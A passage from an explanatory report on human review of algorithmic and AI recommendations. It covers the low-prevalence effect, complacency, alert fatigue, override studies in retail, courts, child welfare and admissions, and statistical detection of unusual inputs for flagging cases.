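*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, provides the most complete evidence on the cause. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", but their sensitivity showed no consistent change. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable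 data.

Feedback after every trial made the shift larger, which is a problem for anyone relying on feedback to keep reviewers alert. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues describe two studies, one of road hazards and one of cancerous blood cells, in which the effect appeared only with feedback. They think laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect for jobs where people seldom find out whether they were right. Loan officers seldom find out, but telling them that the AI is 99% accurate may create much the same expectation.

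Unusual cases also come in many kinds, each rarer than unusual cases as a whole. An officer may see some unusual application every day, but one from a commercial beekeeper only once in two years. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches for items that appeared at very different rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

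These participants knew what they were looking for, such as a tool or a tumour. Errors in an AI's recommendations have no standard appearance, so the figures don't apply directly to people reviewing them.

### Reduced checking

The formula assumes that the officer takes in all the evidence before deciding, but she may not. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that people look at fewer objects in a display when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers disengage from the task more often when there is little to find. If so, paying the officer more for each catch may do little to help with the files she reads without paying attention.

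Automation researchers call insufficient monitoring of a machine *complacency*. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem: designers automate a task because a machine does it better, then ask a person to watch for the moments when it doesn't. She cited vigilance research suggesting that even motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An officer's work is different. Her material stays in view until she moves on, as in the screening tasks in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so the risk is that she moves on too soon rather than that she misses a brief signal.

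Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested complacency in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and later work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that experts show it too, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. An officer with a ringing telephone and 30 files left also has tasks competing for attention.

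People can adjust recommendations often without correcting the worst ones more. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had participants predict the percentile ranks of American school students on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants received a recommendation for each student, from a statistical model or another person, and 184 of the 292 could adjust it. These participants changed 63% of the recommendations overall, including 64% of those with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest. Their changes averaged 11.3 percentiles for the smaller errors and 9.6 for the largest. Their final predictions missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 among participants who couldn't adjust the recommendations.

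This is evidence that people can't be relied on to stop the worst errors, but not that rarity causes the problem. The "largest" errors were the worst quarter of the recommendations, so they were not rare. Participants also saw only the facts that the model had. Recommendations were far off when students did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and the profiles may have given no sign of this. The builder's file has the same limitation when nobody telephones him.

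*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 teachers each graded one piece of student work. They saw which answers were right or wrong and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved 8, teachers who thought an AI had proposed the grade ended up 22% further from the fair grade than those who thought a colleague had. When the work deserved 2, the supposed source of the proposal made no significant difference. Each teacher graded only once, so a run of good recommendations had not made them complacent. Some people evidently defer to AI from the start, and a long run of good recommendations could only increase that deference.

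A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Participants using the existing display of those steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. It is a poor result for a safeguard to raise confidence without improving accuracy. Approval prompts for agents, covered in a later section, carry the same risk.

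People don't always defer to a model, however. In a field experiment at a selective American university, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score shown with each of 19,545 applications. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet a more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Admissions officers considered the score alongside many other inputs, including essays and recommendation letters. Giving a score so little weight limits the harm from its errors, but also the benefit when it is right.

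### Loss of practice

Bainbridge also pointed out that skills deteriorate without use, but that a person usually has to take over from a machine because something is wrong, when she needs more skill than usual.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to detect growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Because the study was observational, a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but got used to searching less thoroughly.

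A modest loss of skill matters a great deal when errors are rare. If 1% of cases contain errors and a miss is as bad as a mistaken objection, a fall in the officer's d′ from 2 to 1.5 cuts the share of errors she catches from 10% to 1%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the share falls from 44% to 22%.

### Alert fatigue

Warning people more often so that they miss fewer errors can cause *alert fatigue*, the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many that don't matter. Hospital prescribing software, for example, has long warned doctors about allergies, interactions between drugs, and doses that are too high for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors dismiss many of these warnings.

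*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate therefore does not prove that clinicians are careless.

Clinicians overrode about 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney-related ones, but reviewers approved 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Clinicians were thus dismissing the mostly useful kidney alerts about as often as the mostly useless allergy alerts. If those rates hold for all the alerts, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 69% of the kidney alerts.

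Signal detection theory explains how additional alerts can make patients less safe. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts a month, 20 of which concern a real danger. If her ability to tell real dangers from false alarms is d′ = 2, and misses and false alarms count equally, she acts on 12.4 of the 20 on average. The hospital then adds 400 alerts, five of which concern a real danger. Only 5% of the 500 alerts now concern a real danger, so she raises her threshold for acting and acts on about 8 of the 25, fewer than before the hospital added the alerts.

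The loss occurs because she can't tell the new alerts from the old. If they looked different, she could keep a lower threshold for the original 100. The loss also depends on how she weighs the two kinds of error. If she treats a missed danger as ten times as bad as a needless change of prescription, she stops about 19 dangers with or without the new alerts, so they add work and almost no benefit. The calculation also optimistically assumes that she reads all 500 alerts with the same care.

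### Inserted test cases

Because real threats are rare, airports add false ones. Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require, inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and in the United States those whose monthly scores are too low must take remedial training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the system has so far been used mainly for training and monitoring. They tested whether inserted cases also help people find real targets.

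In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 test displays with feedback to 250 real ones increased the share of real Ts that participants found, whether the tests came together or were scattered through the session. False alarms remained rare. In a later experiment with 32 participants and two possible targets, the share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

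The benefit didn't extend to targets that the tests left out. When participants looked for both T and O but every test contained a T, they became no better at finding O. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked earlier at items resembling the tested target but didn't inspect more items. A lender could make its officers better at noticing young founders by planting applications from 22-year-old founders, but it can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. A planted file also can't test whether an officer would have telephoned the builder.

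Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forced slower responses and working in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these bursts also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

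Test cases also take time. A lender whose AI is wrong on 10 of 1,000 applications would have to plant 100 errors to bring the share of errors to 10%, giving the officer 10% more files to review. If planting works only by changing what she expects, she will act as if a miss were 11 times as bad as a mistaken objection, catching 46% of the real errors and rejecting about 18 correct recommendations. Telling her that misses matter 11 times as much would take less time, if she acted on it. The lender also has to make sure it never pays out a planted loan.

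An even cheaper method is to tell people they miss more cases than they do. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that both false feedback and motivation work. But if a lender lies to its officers about their performance, they are unlikely to believe its warnings about the AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Many systems show the recommendation first and ask only for approval. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a tool for assessing prisoners in Catalonia in which officials confirm or modify the computer's assessment and never record a separate one. Asking officials for their judgment before showing them the computer's should force them to look at the evidence. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that accuracy in a face-matching study fell steeply whenever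 the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that asking for people's judgment first reduces overreliance.

A stricter test found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy over four successive sets of ten sounds was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

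Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, and the others 65%. The initial answers of those who judged first hadn't become significantly less accurate, so they were abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, but 37.5% did when asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

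The AI in this experiment failed often, so the results apply more to a sudden collapse in performance than to rare errors. When errors are rare, having the officer judge first has another weakness. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no cases, the officer is wrong on 20%, and their errors are independent. She will disagree with the AI on about 21% of cases and be right in only about 4% of those disagreements. By judging first, she can tell that she disagrees with the AI, but not whether this is one of the few cases where she should insist on her own answer.

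Judging each case before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes time, and the AI would have got most cases right. The time may be worthwhile because it keeps people practised at making their own assessments. A lender could initially hide the recommendation on a random tenth of applications, which would take much less time and let it regularly measure how well its officers judge without the AI.

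### Fewer flags and rotation

The drug alert data suggest that a hospital should begin by removing the types of alert that doctors almost always override for good reason. In the figures from Nanji and colleagues, those were the allergy alerts, and removing them would make the kidney alerts easier to notice. Some of the discarded alerts would have been right. A hospital can estimate how many by having someone review a sample of overrides of each type. The override rate alone isn't enough, because it was almost the same for allergy and kidney alerts. With the outlier warnings discussed in the previous section, too, each additional false alarm makes the next warning weaker evidence that something is wrong.

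Rotation could mean sharing the reviewing among more people, or moving one person between reviewing the AI and deciding without it. Shorter turns may reduce mind wandering, but they don't change the threshold, because each officer still sees an AI that is almost always right. The evidence is better for periods of unassisted work. In another flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that participants who did the monitoring task themselves for a short period in the middle of a session then detected more of the automation's failures than participants who never did.

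Such periods also preserve skill, but they lead to more wrong decisions. In the first section's invented example, the officer is right on 79% of applications alone and the AI on 86%, so one unassisted day of 50 applications would produce about 3.5 fewer correct decisions than following the AI. The lender can avoid most of that loss by showing her the AI's recommendation after she has decided, while she can still change her mind. She would still get the practice, but would again have to choose between her own answer and that of an AI she has rarely seen fail.

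## What records of real overrides show

A lender that lets its officers overrule an AI soon has a record of their overrides. Suppose one officer overrode the AI 200 times last year. She approved 120 applicants whom it would have rejected and refused 80 whom it would have approved. Of the 120 borrowers, 90 repaid and 30 defaulted. If a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $5,000, the 120 loans lost $60,000 in total, even though three-quarters of them were repaid. The lender would have done better to follow the AI and make none of these loans.

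The 80 refusals are harder to score, because the officer's record can't show whether those applicants would have repaid. If 10% of them would have defaulted, as the AI predicted, the refusals cost the lender $32,000. If her telephone calls correctly identified a group in which half would have defaulted, the refusals saved the lender $160,000.

This is the *selective labels* problem. Bail decisions have it too, since a detained defendant cannot miss a court date or reoffend. *Man and machine*, the review of research on judges and algorithms, describes the tempting solution of assuming that detained defendants would have reoffended as often as released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. For the loan officer, that means assuming that 10% of the 80 would have defaulted. This gives a loss of $32,000, but only because the method assumes she knew nothing relevant beyond the file.

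The review also warns of *omitted payoffs*, aims that the measured outcome leaves out. A judge passing sentence may care about retribution and deterrence as well as reoffending, so a sentence that departs from a risk score doesn't prove that the judge disputes the score. The problem is smaller in bail decisions where judges must by law consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

### Random assignment of cases and of discretion

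Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which lets researchers evaluate decisions without seeing what would have happened if the judge had decided differently. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 120 reoffend or miss court. The stricter judge releases 700, of whom 90 do.

To compare the stricter judge with an algorithm, a researcher can start with the lenient judge's 800 releases, whose outcomes are on record, and have the algorithm choose 100 of them to detain. If 50 of those 100 were among the 120 failures, 700 people would remain free and 70 would fail. Choosing the 100 at random would leave about 105 failures. The stricter judge, with 90 failures, did better than chance but worse than the algorithm. This comparison doesn't assume that the judge lacked private information,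 because any effect it had on her decisions is already reflected in her 90 failures.

*Man and machine* describes a 2018 study of bail in which Kleinberg and colleagues used random assignment for a similar purpose. The method can't show how the 200 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained would have behaved if released, so the researchers tried several assumptions about such defendants. Some of the clearest broken-leg cases may be in that group. For example, any judge would probably detain a defendant who threatens a witness in the courtroom.

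A company can go further by randomly letting some overrides take effect, blocking others, and comparing the results. A shop can do this with decisions about stock or prices, though a court could hardly do it with a judge's release orders.

### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each product in the experiment, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they increased it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle and reduced it for mature and declining products.

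This looks like the pattern the break-even rule predicts. The tool has little sales data on a part for a recent car model, and a merchant may know that more of those cars will soon need repairs. It has plenty of data on a part that has sold for fifteen years. But the result doesn't show that the merchants could tell growing products from declining ones. An optimistic merchant who kept every product the tool recommended removing would also gain on growing products and lose on declining ones. If that is what happened, the retailer could get most of the benefit from a rule that keeps growth-stage products on the shelves.

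*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports similar results in field data from another large retailer, where managers could improve forecasts by selectively overriding the models when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high. They could also make forecasts worse when stakeholders pressured them or they had the wrong incentives. A manager whose boss complains about empty shelves but never about unsold stock has a reason to raise every forecast, whatever she knows about the product.

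In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments at the online fashion company Zalando to test whether a company can predict which overrides will help. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country, and category managers, who specialise in goods such as men's outdoor sportswear, can lower the price further. The experiments randomly blocked these overrides, and the managers didn't know about the blocking in the first experiment.

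That experiment lasted 15 days and included only the half of the overrides that looked worst in advance. The researchers ranked the overrides by using the company's forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because it is a percentage of a small total, in which losses on some products offset gains on others.

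The second experiment blocked overrides of every quality and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. Managers had overridden the algorithm for around 7% of product-country pairs. For those pairs, blocking the override raised prices by about 14% and cut revenue by 38%, with no significant average effect on profit. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to increase it, though not significantly.

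Both experiments were short. If blocking a discount leaves unsold coats in the warehouse at the end of winter, the company may have to sell them at a loss later, and a two-week experiment could miss that cost.

The bad overrides may have done badly because managers chose the same discount for every country, while the algorithm could charge more where demand was stronger. The good overrides are harder to explain. The ones that made money had scored well in the company's own forecasts, so the forecasts must already have reflected at least part of what made those prices good. Private information therefore cannot fully explain them, although managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. Huelden and colleagues think these overrides worked because managers can exceed the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change per week, and do well when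 the forecast for their price is good.

On that account, the managers helped more by giving a second opinion that made it safe to break a rule than by supplying a fact the algorithm lacked. If a manager saw a trend that the data didn't show, the forecast would rate her override poorly, and anyone who copied the method by blocking poorly rated overrides would reject it. The first experiment shows that such overrides, if there were any, didn't make up for the bad ones, but it doesn't show that there were none.

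Warehouse workers override software for more physical reasons. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packing at the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers get instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. The researchers distinguish *information deviations*, in which workers have a better solution because they have information the algorithm lacks, from *complexity deviations*, in which they can't or don't want to carry out the instructions exactly.

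They then built a new algorithm that predicts when a worker is likely to switch to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. In an experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. According to the Olin Blog, published by the business school of Washington University in St. Louis, the company may spend more on boxes but saves more by avoiding delays.

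The old algorithm was designed to fill boxes efficiently but didn't account for how hard they were to pack. Workers who switched to a bigger box were often responding to that omission, which affected ordinary packages every day. When software can predict an override from the order alone, the cause is probably a recurring gap in the system's instructions, and fixing the instructions helps more than asking workers to override better. However, most switching continued under the new algorithm. The experiment also compared two sets of instructions rather than workers with and without discretion, so it can't show how often the workers' own solutions were better.

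### Faulty scores at the child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, a fault gave hotline staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores that workers should have seen, so they examined whether overrides were more common when the displayed score was wrong. They couldn't know what would have happened to a child if the worker had decided differently.

Lee and colleagues summarise the finding this way: workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score misestimated the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. In a follow-up paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues call overrides that respond to such errors *corrective overrides*. The finding is more encouraging than those of the laboratory studies in which people followed misleading predictions.

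*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out that the workers could see the correct information in the county's data systems. The fault affected inputs about a family's earlier involvement with child welfare, so the score could treat a family with a long history as though it had a short one, while the person taking the call had access to the full history. That history was private information in the sense used here only because of the fault.

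The finding doesn't show that anyone recognised a faulty score. A worker might estimate the risk herself from the call and the records, with estimates that vary around the correct score with a standard deviation of 3 points. If she overrides whenever the displayed score is more than 5 points from her estimate, she will override about 10% of correct scores and 37% of scores that are 4 points too low, without suspecting a fault. A worker who ignored the score would also disagree more often with wrong scores.

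The override affects the family in the same way whether the worker noticed the fault or simply disagreed with the score, but the difference matters to the county. A worker who recognises that a family's history is missing from the score can report the problem, and the county can then correct every score. If she only thinks that a particular score is too low, nobody has a reason to examine the software.

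Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. A decision that goes against a mid-range score is therefore weak evidence that the caseworker thought the score was wrong, because she may not have considered it.

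Overrides can be judged by their effect on racial disparities as well as by their accuracy. According to Lee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues studied the same hotline and found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% with the workers' decisions. That reduction is important, but it doesn't show whether the workers chose the right families to investigate.

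### Judges and risk scores

Judges often override risk scores. The first randomized trial of a risk score in real court decisions tested the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which calculates a defendant's risk from nine factors. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them about 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine*. That figure includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway, so the PSA influenced fewer decisions than it suggests. Judges who saw the recommendations released people who then reoffended, and were harsh to people who wouldn't have, at rates that did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without the PSA.

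The PSA's advice may not have been very good, so a null result like this doesn't necessarily mean that the judges ignored good advice. When Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone, the PSA made more errors and recommended cash bail for more people who didn't need it. The judges were probably sensible to ignore some of those recommendations.

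Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a different tool, which Virginia introduced to guide felony sentencing. The defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from its advice. Being Black predicted a longer sentence than the tool's advice implied, and the other characteristics predicted a more lenient one. These facts are easy to record, and risk tools usually take age into account already. Software could therefore have learned to predict much of the judges' disagreement with the tool, which suggests that the disagreement did not come mainly from rare facts about individual cases.

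The treatment of young defendants shows why such disagreement is hard to evaluate. Lee and colleagues report that the Virginia judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. The judges may have doubted the scores, or they may have accepted them but had another aim, like the officer who approves a risky loan to support a young founder. The judges also used the scores less over time, whereas research on complacency might suggest that they would use them more.

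Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the tool's advice to divert low-risk offenders from prison would have shortened sentences, reduced imprisonment, and slightly increased reoffending. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had correctly identified some of those they imprisoned as especially dangerous, reoffending would have increased by more than the estimate.

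In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used the random assignment of bail cases to estimate how each judge's overrides compared with the algorithm. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. A judge who overrides at random resembles the one in the earlier example whose 700 releases led to about 105 failures.

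Details from case reports helped a model predict the decisions of the remaining tenth of judges, who did better, but not those of the others. *Man and machine* found that the better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The others were significantly more likely to detain defendants with an address in another state. Such an address wasn't particularly predictive of misconduct, though it sounds like a good reason to expect someone to miss court.

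The study had only 62 judges, so a tenth is about six people. A lender that ranked its own officers this way would need to guard against luck, since the best of 62 officers will look good in any year even if all are equally skilled. It could check whether the same officers did well the following year. This objection is weaker for the judges, because luck alone wouldn't explain why the better group responded to more relevant facts.

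Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study also suggests that judges' private impressions do more harm than good on average. They trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and releases based on the model led to less crime than the judges' own. The model could reproduce only the parts of a judge's reasoning that depended on recorded facts, so whatever else influenced the judges, such as a defendant's manner or their own tiredness, must on balance have made their decisions worse. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor crimes and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

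But an average can hide useful private information. If a judge learns something decisive in one case in 50 and reacts to irrelevant impressions in ten others, a model that ignores both will do better than she does overall but still get the one case wrong.

Overrides can also narrow racial disparities, as those by hotline workers did, or widen them. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Albright of a Kentucky reform that set a default bail decision from each defendant's risk score. Judges replaced the default with a harsher decision more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened racial disparities.

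### Admissions officers who saw one of two scores

In the admissions experiment mentioned earlier, officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random. Lee and colleagues could therefore determine whether the score itself changed anyone's decision, which the court and hotline records do not show. Both models used the same kinds of information, but one had learned from one year of past admissions and the other from two.

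The scores differed for 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score raised their chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Larger gaps between the two scores didn't produce consistently larger effects. The estimate rules out an average increase of much more than one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the higher score could still have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter.

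Lee and colleagues suggest that officers may have given the scores little weight, or may have taken them seriously but treated small differences as unimportant. The university had described the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, so an officer who went against it wasn't rejecting a recommendation. The same officers might respond differently if the screen displayed "reject".

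The experiment also doesn't show whether their decisions were good, because admission has no outcome comparable to a default or a missed court date. The models predicted only what the university would have decided in the past.

### Private information and unusual cases

How often people override an AI is a poor guide to how well they do it. The rate was about 6% among Alibaba's packers, 7% at Zalando and 30% in the bail trial, but these figures don't measure whether the overrides were good. A high rate can, however, imply that many overrides were in routine cases. If 5% of bail cases were unusual, judges who overrode 30% of recommendations must have made at least five-sixths of their overrides in routine cases. If 5% of cases at Zalando or Alibaba were unusual, most of the overrides there could have been in unusual cases, though the rates alone don't establish that they were.

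The next table sets out what the studies suggest about the source of people's advantage, where they had one.

| Setting | Possible source of a good override | Did good overrides fall on unusual cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Car parts | Knowledge of new products, or general optimism that happened to suit them | Perhaps, since growth-stage products have short sales histories |
| Fashion prices | A trend not yet in the data, or freedom from the algorithm's limits | Unknown, because the ranking measured expected margin |
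| Packing | Seeing and handling the items | Often not, since software could predict many of the changes |
| Child-welfare hotline | Records and call details that the score missed | Yes, in that the scores had faulty inputs |
| Bail | Relevant details in the case reports | Unknown |
| Admissions | Recommendation letters, which the models didn't have | Unknown, and nobody could measure which decisions were good |

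The hotline is the only setting in which researchers knew which scores were faulty and could check whether workers were more likely to override them. The workers also had advantages that the judges may have lacked. Their evidence concerned what the score was meant to measure, and it came from records and a conversation that they had to go through anyway. A judge can easily notice an out-of-state address or a defendant's manner in court, but it is harder to tell what either one means.

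A study of student advising at Georgia State University comes closer than most to measuring how often people use information the algorithm lacks. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that advisers had plausibly used such information to target about two-thirds of their interventions. People can also use it badly, as the judges who reacted to out-of-state addresses did.

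Even the judges' case reports can't fully settle whether good overriders have private information, because the researchers could test only details that somebody had written down. If a judge acts on something she saw in the courtroom and nobody records it, her override looks the same as a guess. Good results over many cases would show that she knew something, but not what it was. Similarly, a loan officer who approves the builder because his customer has paid may leave no record of the call.

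Official records can miss overrides. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithms tended to move discretion into less visible parts of the organisation. If a lender made its officers justify every override, some might change an entry on the form until the AI's recommendation matched their own decision. The record would then show that they had followed the recommendation.

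Small numbers also make it hard to measure the effect of overrides in unusual cases. The bail trial had 1,891 cases, and its main outcomes occurred in nearly 30% of them. If half the cases came with a score and half didn't, chance could produce a difference of about four percentage points between the two groups. If 5% of the cases were unusual, that would be only about 95 cases, and chance could produce a difference of about 18 points. Overrides could therefore do a great deal of good or harm in unusual cases without this showing in the trial's results.

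## Detecting unusual inputs automatically

A lender learns months later, if ever, whether a loan officer was right to override the AI. The software must flag an unusual application while the officer is still reviewing it, so it can use only that application and data from past cases. A *detector* computes a score s(x) from the inputs x, with higher scores for less familiar inputs. The software flags the application when s(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold.

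The lender can set the threshold without having seen a single unusual case:

1. Set aside 1,000 routine applications that played no part in building the detector.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 950th score as the threshold.
4. Score each new application and flag it if its score is at least that high.

About 5% of new routine applications will then set off a false alarm, if they resemble the 1,000. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested three detectors on medical models and set the threshold for two of them this way, at the 95th percentile of routine scores. A lender might prefer another percentile, depending on how much false alarms cost it.

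The procedure doesn't show how many unusual cases the flag will catch. That depends on how differently unusual and routine cases score. Researchers usually measure this difference by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual case scores higher than a randomly chosen routine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and one that does no better than chance has 50%.

The simplest detector is a range check, which is enough to flag the 22-year-old founder because every past borrower was at least 25. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* describes models that speed up activation likelihood estimation, a method of combining brain-imaging studies. The models predicted poorly for one real dataset that was far outside their training data. The developers now accept predictions only for datasets of 10 to 150 experiments,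 each with at most 300 subjects. These limits were easy to set because the developers knew the exact ranges in their training data.

Range checks become less useful as the number of inputs grows. If a lender flags every application with a value in the most extreme 1% for any of 40 independent inputs, it will flag a third of its routine applications.

### Distance from the training data

A range check looks at one input at a time, so it misses unusual combinations. Suppose turnover and bank deposits have a correlation of 0.9 among past borrowers. The lender standardises both by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A business at (2, 2) has turnover and deposits two standard deviations above average, while one at (2, −2) has the same turnover but deposits two standard deviations below average. A deposit figure of −2 is no rarer than one of 2, so a range check treats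 the two businesses alike.

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 0.19. The business at (2, 2) has a squared distance of (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, and the one at (2, −2) has a squared distance of (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or 80. The difference between the two features has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a difference of 4 is nearly nine standard deviations from the average.

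If the two features jointly follow a normal distribution, 95% of routine businesses have a squared distance below 6.0. The detector therefore flags (2, −2) but not (2, 2). An officer who opens the flagged file might find a mistyped figure or a shop that takes most of its money in cash, but she can't tell which from the squared distance alone.

A single average and covariance matrix describe some data badly. If a lender's past borrowers are all either small cafés or large factories, a medium-sized firm may be close to the overall average even though it resembles no past borrower. A *nearest-neighbour* detector handles this better because it scores each case by its distance to the closest past cases, such as the average distance to the nearest ten.

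For images and sound, the distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of similarity, since moving a photograph slightly sideways changes almost every pixel. Neural networks convert an input into lists of numbers that describe its features before they produce an answer. The Mahalanobis detector that Park and colleagues tested uses those lists to measure how far an input is from the nearest class, such as the nearest type of skin lesion.

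Distances also depend on which inputs they include. If the file contains 30 details that have nothing to do with repayment, an applicant with unusual values for them will look unfamiliar even though the AI's prediction is sound. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* proposes using the trained model to determine which inputs matter.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

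A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer. Its *confidence* is the highest of these probabilities, and a detector can flag cases where the confidence is low. This method needs no stored training data, but low confidence can have two causes. A shop may resemble thousands of past borrowers, half of whom defaulted, so the case is familiar but the outcome is hard to predict. Or the AI may have no close precedents, as with the 22-year-old founder.

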